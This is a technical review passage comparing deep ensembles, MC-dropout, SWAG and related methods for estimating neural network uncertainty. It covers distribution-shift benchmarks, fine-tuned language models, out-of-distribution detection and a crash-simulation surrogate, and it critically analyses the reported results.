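Averaging over seeds removes the variation they cause, but that variation can still reflect uncertainty about the world. The average of enough posterior samples also stops changing, yet their spread still measures the uncertainty that remains given the data. In the two-basin example, averaging a thousand runs gives a very stable 0.67 but doesn't show which basin is right. The disagreement between runs is evidence that the data allow more than one answer, though the amount of disagreement may not match the actual uncertainty.

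*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that the variance across an ensemble generally doesn't match the posterior variance. In a linear model with more weights than data points, the scale α of the initial weights acts as the prior scale, so if the actual prior scale is τ, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². In a test with 60 weights and 20 training points, the variance of 256 trained models differed from the predicted value by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the posterior only when the two scales were equal.

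In the linear model, the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every input, so the ensemble's disagreement ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does, and a single constant would correct its size. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for this model.

Young's other example is a stronger objection. In region B, each label matches a single hidden coin flip with probability 0.9. All the training data come from region A, where the labels don't depend on the flip. The mutual information between the flip and a label in B is 0.368 nats, and no amount of data from A can reduce it. Young trained groups of eight small networks to predict labels in B across many simulated versions of this problem. All of them learned to predict one half, which is the correct forecast. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training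 to 0.00035, so judging by disagreement, the uncertainty would look like noise even though one label from B would greatly reduce it. Ordinary deep ensembles don't train on simulated versions of a problem, and Young considers the linear case closer to them, but this example still shows that disagreement can vanish because training went well.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies models with a random, fixed hidden layer and a trained output layer that starts at zero, with more hidden units than training points. The variance between these models measures how much a prediction would change with a bigger model, because it equals the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of an infinitely wide one. In general, this variance has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation, although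 it is proportional to a Gaussian process's posterior variance if the random features are Gaussian.

In these models the disagreement disappears as the hidden layer gets wider, even without new data. The infinitely wide networks that He and colleagues study still disagree, because each one starts as a different random function and keeps part of it wherever the data don't correct it. Initialising the output layer to zero would remove that random function. So whether the members of a very wide ensemble disagree at all far from the data can depend on how one layer is initialised.

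## Benchmarks under distribution shift and after fine-tuning

Distribution shift means that the test data differ systematically from the training data, as when a network trained on animal photographs from one set of cameras is tested on photographs from cameras in a new forest. Accuracy usually falls, so confidence should fall with it. In *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and others compared a few popular methods on shifted data. According to Seligmann and colleagues, Ovadia's group concluded that deep ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference did worst.

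### How many networks a cheaper method is worth

In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues proposed a common scale for comparing such methods, the deep ensemble equivalent. It is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that scores at least as well as the method, with interpolation between whole numbers. For example, if two networks have an NLL of 0.40 and three have 0.36, a method with an NLL of 0.38 has a deep ensemble equivalent of 2.5. Before comparing the method with the ensembles, they find the best temperature for each by tuning on one half of the test set and scoring on the other.

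With 100 samples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MC-dropout performed like a deep ensemble of 1.1 to 1.5 networks, and SWAG like one of 2.0 to 6.0. SWAG's gains level off as samples are added. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, it matched an ensemble of 2.3 networks with 5 samples, 5.2 with 50 and 5.9 with 100. The lowest MC-dropout results are barely better than a single network. The VGG networks were all trained with dropout, and on CIFAR-10 their NLL was 0.223 whether dropout was on or off at prediction time.

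Snapshot ensembles did much better. They repeatedly raise the learning rate during one long run so that the weights can leave their basin, and they save a network at the end of each cycle. On the CIFAR datasets, 100 snapshots performed as well as deep ensembles of 6 to 100 networks. But each cycle took 40 passes through the data, so 100 cycles took as much computation as 10 to 13 ordinary training runs.

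These tests used familiar images, and a good score on them should be treated with caution as evidence for a theory. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues averaged a single ResNet-50's predictions over 50 random crops and flips of each test image. The NLL was 0.805, the same as for an average of ten separate networks that were each given only the central crop. Averaging over crops uses one setting of the weights, so it is neither an average over training randomness nor an approximation to the posterior.

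### Corrupted images

Seligmann and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the NLL for a 20-layer residual network.

| Method | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.296 | 0.518 | 0.863 | 1.494 |
| MC-dropout | 0.216 | 0.400 | 0.733 | 1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.593 | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.174 | 0.305 | 0.518 | 0.937 |
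| MultiSWAG | 0.258 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.841 |

The deep ensemble is clearly ahead on clean images, but at the highest level of corruption, level 5, MultiSWAG is best and SWAG matches the deep ensemble. Confidence explains most of this change. From clean images to level 5, the deep ensemble's average confidence fell from 94% to 81% while its accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. SWAG's confidence fell from 88% to 71% and its accuracy from 92% to 70%, so it was underconfident on clean images and about right on badly corrupted ones. SWAG was already six points less confident than the deep ensemble on clean images, which is about three-fifths of the ten-point difference at level 5.

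MC-dropout lost accuracy too. It matched the single network on clean images but was six points worse at level 5, with 62.9% against 68.9%.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Blurring a photograph by computer is an artificial kind of shift. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. They took six of its ten tasks:

- iWildCam: which of 182 animal species a camera trap photographed, with new camera locations in the test set.
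- FMoW: which of 62 types of building or land use a satellite image shows, with images from different years, scored on the region where the model does worst.
- RxRx1: which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, with new experimental batches.
- PovertyMap: how wealthy an African village is, from satellite images.
- CivilComments: whether an online comment is toxic, scored on the worst of several groups of comments, which depend on the demographic groups they mention.
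- Amazon: how many stars a product review gave, with new reviewers.

The first three start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Every ensemble member starts from that same network, with a new, randomly initialised last layer, and continues training on the new task (fine-tuning). The table gives scores on the shifted test images. Its last row is the NLL from giving every class the same probability.

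| Method | Animals: accuracy | Animals: NLL | Land use: accuracy | Land use: NLL | Cells: accuracy | Cells: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 1.51 | 31.0% | 5.44 | 8.3% | 7.20 |
| MC-dropout | 71.0% | 1.46 | 30.7% | 5.40 | 8.3% | 7.50 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 1.32 | 30.8% | 4.91 | 8.6% | 7.55 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 75.2% | 1.07 | 34.2% | 3.45 | 12.2% | 5.68 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% | 1.01 | 33.8% | 3.24 | 12.6% | 5.82 |
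| Equal probabilities | – | 5.20 | – | 4.13 | – | 7.04 |

An ensemble of five networks beats every method that uses a single training run, on all three tasks and both scores. Adding SWAG to the ensemble changes the scores little by comparison. MC-dropout scores almost the same as a single network.

On the land use and cell tasks, the single network, MC-dropout and SWAG all have a worse NLL than a prediction that gives every class equal probability, although they are right far more often than chance. In the worst region for land use, the single network is right 31% of the time, but its average confidence is 84%. The ensemble is right 34% of the time, and its average confidence is 61%, which is still much too high. Much of the ensemble's advantage in NLL on these tasks therefore comes from reducing extreme overconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues didn't include a single network with a tuned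 temperature, which would have shown how much of that reduction requires five networks. The gains in accuracy are safer evidence for ensembling, because changing a single network's temperature can't alter which class it ranks first.

The reported error bars for the ensembles are probably too narrow. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed each repeat ensemble of five by leaving out a different one, so any two repeats share four members.

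The figures for familiar animal photographs also seem to contain a mistake. The paper reports that ensembling reduced accuracy on this split, from 81.3% for single networks to 75.2%. But the ensemble's accuracy on the shifted photographs is also 75.2%, and its NLL is nearly identical on the two splits (1.067 and 1.068). It looks as if someone scored the shifted images twice. An ensemble that used the Laplace approximation has different figures for the two splits, and it was more accurate than its members on familiar images, as one would expect.

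Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart, had an NLL of 1.62 on the animals, worse than a single network's. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this repulsion drives the networks away from good pretrained weights.

### The noise term in the wealth predictions

PovertyMap is the only large regression task, and its networks are trained from scratch. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.52 for the deep ensemble, 0.49 for both MC-dropout and the single network, and 0.47 for SWAG. The margins of error were all about 0.08, too large to rank the methods.

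The NLL differs a lot more: 11.9 for the single network, 12.6 for SWAG, 6.9 for MC-dropout and 6.1 for the ensemble. This mostly repeats the problem with the 2021 regression test. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, the value a single network reaches when it learns the noise during training. On the shifted images, the single network's typical error is 0.52. With these two numbers, the Gaussian formula gives an NLL of 12.0, so the understated noise accounts for nearly all of the single network's score.

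Any method that adds spread will look good here. The single network's typical error on familiar test images was 0.42. Using that as the standard deviation for every prediction would have given an NLL of about 0.8 on the shifted images, far better than any of the averages.

### Fine-tuned language models

For the two text tasks, every network started from DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that much larger models have since superseded. The last column is for Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference that learns a Gaussian for each weight in the last layers only.

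| Test set and score | Single network | MC-dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | Variational last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments: accuracy | 91.6% | 91.8% | 87.7% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| All comments: calibration error | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| All comments: NLL | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.204 | 0.333 |
| Worst group: accuracy | 42.0% | 32.6% | 44.8% | 41.9% | 53.7% |
| Worst group: calibration error | 0.353 | 0.417 | 0.197 | 0.349 | 0.362 |
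| Worst group: NLL | 1.455 | 1.391 | 0.872 | 1.416 | 2.192 |
| Reviews: accuracy | 65.5% | 65.7% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| Reviews: calibration error | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.154 |
| Reviews: NLL | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.898 |

When people fine-tune large transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, a deep ensemble is hardly better than a single network on any measure. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles bring no benefit in this setting and that SWAG has the best calibration.

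The claim about SWAG is true only for the worst group of comments. On reviews, MC-dropout has a lower calibration error and SWAG has a worse NLL than a single network. On comments as a whole, SWAG's calibration error is more than ten times the single network's. SWAG is right 88% of the time there, but its average confidence is only about 73%, compared with 93% for the single network. SWAG seems to be less confident about everything, which helps on the group where the networks do badly. Raising the single network's temperature would probably have had much the same effect, without the loss of accuracy.

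### Why these ensembles failed

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members converge to the same peak of the posterior because they all start close together. This fits the framework of averages well. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the average runs over all the starting weights. After pretraining, it runs only over the new layers and the batch order. If θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights, φ₀ for the starting weights of the new layers and b for the batch order, the distribution of training outcomes is

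∫∫ δ((θ, φ) − A_{h,b}^t(θ_pre, φ₀)) p(φ₀) p(b) dφ₀ db.

The earlier two-weight model shows what can go wrong when every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained network. Training on the point (1, 0) fixed w₁ at 3 and never moved w₂, so random starts with a standard deviation of 1 gave predictions at (1, 2) with a standard deviation of 2. If every member instead inherits w₂ = 0.5 from the pretrained network, they all predict exactly 4, and the standard deviation is 0.

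That agreement is justified if the pretraining data determined w₂, because the posterior given both datasets is then narrow too. Otherwise, 0.5 is one random draw that every member repeats.

The results show that ensemble members barely disagree on text. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the NLL below their average NLL only where they assign different probabilities to the correct class, so the size of the drop measures their disagreement. The drop was 0.003 on comments and 0.015 on reviews, compared with 0.45 on animals and 1.5 on cells.

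But the shared start can't be the whole cause, because the image networks also all started from a single ImageNet checkpoint, and ensembles worked very well on the images. Each image network had one new layer, while the text networks had two.

A more likely explanation is that a shared start matters when fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far from it. Seligmann and colleagues doubt that training length is responsible, since they made similar numbers of updates on the animals (97,000) and the comments (84,000). However, the learning rate was three times higher for the animals. Their optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each update, so a weight could move roughly 2.9 in total on the animals and 0.84 on the comments. The text networks were also trained on each example only three to five times, against 12 to 90 for the images, and validation accuracy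 on the reviews was still rising after three passes.

The variational models support this. They started from the same DistilBERT checkpoint but fitted the tasks more closely, and were more accurate and far more overconfident. Ensembling them lowered the NLL from 0.333 to 0.265 on all comments and from 0.898 to 0.748 on reviews. So models that start from the same checkpoint can still disagree in useful ways, and it is too strong to say that ensembling has no benefit, even on these two datasets.

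It is unclear how far these results apply to current language models. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. One common way to fine-tune a large model is to freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added ones, called low-rank adapters. An ensemble of adapters averages over even less variation, because its members share the same frozen weights however long they train. SWAG over adapters, which *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* used in 2026 for a different purpose, likewise covers only the movement of the added weights during training.

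### One larger network instead

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network can match an ensemble's gains in accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. They report that the members' diversity, by any measure, contributes little to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data and instead correlates with how much a larger single network would improve on the original. They also find that an ensemble's performance on shifted data follows from its performance on familiar data, so the ensemble has no special robustness.

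Seligmann and colleagues' results for cells fit this last claim remarkably well:

| Method | Familiar batches | New batches | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.5% | 8.3% | 79% |
| MC-dropout | 10.6% | 8.3% | 78% |
| SWAG | 11.0% | 8.6% | 78% |
| Deep ensemble | 15.6% | 12.2% | 78% |
| MultiSWAG | 16.1% | 12.6% | 78% |

The ensemble is better on new batches because it is better everywhere. This pattern doesn't always hold, since MC-dropout lost far more accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than a single network that was equally accurate on clean ones.

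Some theory also supports the link between ensemble diversity and model size. In Dern and colleagues' random-feature models, disagreement between ensemble members measures exactly how much a bigger model would change the prediction.

Averaging can still improve accuracy when the networks are large. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a single WideResNet, the largest network they used on that dataset, had an error rate of 19.3%, while an ensemble of 100 of them had an error rate of 15.8%.

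Another reply is that separating noise in the data from uncertainty about the model requires several predictions that can disagree, so one network's probabilities aren't enough. Abe and colleagues' finding weakens this reply because it suggests that the disagreement adds little on unfamiliar data. The separation matters more when choosing which examples to label next.

Finally, ensembles are convenient because members can train separately on modest hardware, and anyone can add another later. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles are a practical way to get these improvements, but they dispute that ensembles offer something a single network can't.

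### Detecting unfamiliar images in 2026

Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that random seeds produce the wrong kind of disagreement. They train each member on only the highest-loss examples in every batch, and the fraction kept differs between members. With 20 members, the fractions are evenly spaced from 50% to 100%. They reason that hard examples resemble the inputs a network might receive after a shift. In terms of the averages described earlier, this method varies a hyperparameter as well as the initialization.

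They also measure disagreement differently. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probabilities that any member assigns. Epistemic uncertainty is then the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that a distribution within those ranges can have. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the highest entropy is 0.97 bits and the lowest is 0.47, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.50 bits, whereas mutual information would be only 0.09 bits.

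The experiment tested how well epistemic uncertainty from ResNet-18 networks, an old design, trained on CIFAR-10 could identify images from other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for two of these datasets. The middle row shows the results of applying the new measure to an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Ensemble | Measure | CIFAR-100 images | Photographs of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.900 |
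| Ordinary | Entropy range | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Trained on hard examples | Entropy range | 0.925 | 0.927 |

More than half of the improvement comes from changing the measure, without training the networks differently. This weakens the view that random starts give poor information about epistemic uncertainty, since part of the problem was how people summarised that information.

It is also unclear whether simulated shift explains the rest. With five members, raising the smallest fraction from 50% to 90% left the scores almost unchanged, even though the members then train on nearly the same examples. The new training also raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.7% to 96.4%. If Abe and colleagues are right, that increase alone should improve performance on unfamiliar images.

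Wang and colleagues' method again did best on Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue from hospitals with different scanners. In this test, they rejected the most uncertain cases first and measured accuracy on the rest. Results on this dataset need some care, because Seligmann and colleagues found in 2023 that nearly all of the accuracy lost there came from batch normalisation using averages recorded on the training images. When they computed the averages from the test batches instead, the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals disappeared.

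### A crash simulation

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared MC-dropout with a deep ensemble for predicting the results of crash simulations. A conventional simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier takes about 15 minutes. Chavare ran 90 of these with different thicknesses for the beam's two steel parts, using 85 for training and five for testing. The simulations were used to train GeoTransolver, a recent transformer design with 6 million parameters, to predict the beam's movement over 101 time steps.

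The MC-dropout network learned its dropout rates with Concrete Dropout and made 50 forward passes per prediction. The ensemble had ten networks without dropout. For one point on the front of the beam, each method gave a predicted position and a band of two standard deviations on either side, which should contain about 95% of the true positions.

MC-dropout's bands contained all of them, and the ensemble's contained 42%. The ensemble members were more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% against 4.5% for MC-dropout. Chavare concludes that MC-dropout gave the only trustworthy uncertainty estimate, with a tenth as many training runs.

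The individual simulations tell a more complicated story. Here they are in order of the thickness of the first steel part:

| Thickness | MC-dropout: band width | MC-dropout: coverage | Ensemble: band width | Ensemble: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 mm | 14.5 mm | 100% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 2.00 mm | 14.3 mm | 100% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 2.62 mm | 15.3 mm | 100% | 10.0 mm | 65% |
| 2.77 mm | 14.1 mm | 100% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
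| 2.79 mm | 12.6 mm | 100% | 11.1 mm | 67% |

Chavare gives 2.6 mm as the upper limit for this part, so the last three designs lie outside the stated range. (The range may be misprinted, since these designs come from the same 90 simulations.) The ensemble's bands are about three times as wide for these three designs. MC-dropout's bands are no wider, and across the five tests their width has almost no correlation with the network's error. A constant band of 7 mm either side would have been about as informative as MC-dropout's. The ensemble would be more help to an engineer deciding which designs to simulate properly, even though its bands are much too narrow.

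The ensemble's bands were narrow because nine of the ten networks converged to almost the same solution and shared an error, which can't be detected from their disagreement. The extra width for the thick designs came mainly from the tenth network, which trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. It would be unwise to rely on one failed run for a warning.

These results come from five simulations. The 101 time steps in each are points on one smooth curve, so they are far from 101 independent tests. Learned dropout also still has a setting to choose, although Chavare suggests otherwise. Its training loss includes an entropy term that pulls the dropout rates towards one half, and Chavare set the term's weight by hand at 0.001. A different weight might well have given wider or narrower bands.

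### Scores and costs

A deep ensemble's training time and memory grow in proportion to its number of members, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, while MC-dropout stores one set of weights. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, SWAG took 1.0 to 1.5 times as long to train as a single network and had to store 10 to 30 snapshots.

| Year | Setting | Network | Method | Score | Training runs | Passes per prediction |
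|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Familiar CIFAR images | VGG-16*, WideResNet* | MC-dropout | Worth 1.1–1.5 networks | 1 | 100 |
| 2020 | Familiar CIFAR images | VGG-16*, ResNets*, WideResNet* | SWAG | Worth 2.0–6.0 networks | 1, extended | 100 |
| 2023 | Animals, new cameras | ResNet-50* | MC-dropout | NLL 1.46 | 1 | 10 |
| 2023 | Animals, new cameras | ResNet-50* | SWAG | NLL 1.32 | 1.5 | 10 |
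| 2023 | Animals, new cameras | ResNet-50* | Deep ensemble | NLL 1.07 | 5 | 5 |
| 2023 | Reviews, new reviewers | DistilBERT* | MC-dropout | NLL 0.789 | 1 | 10 |
| 2023 | Reviews, new reviewers | DistilBERT* | SWAG | NLL 0.840 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2023 | Reviews, new reviewers | DistilBERT* | Deep ensemble | NLL 0.800 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 against places | ResNet-18* | Deep ensemble | AUROC 0.900 | 20 | 20 |
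| 2026 | Crash simulation | GeoTransolver | MC-dropout | 100% coverage, target 95% | 1 | 50 |
| 2026 | Crash simulation | GeoTransolver | Deep ensemble | 42% coverage, target 95% | 10 | 10 |
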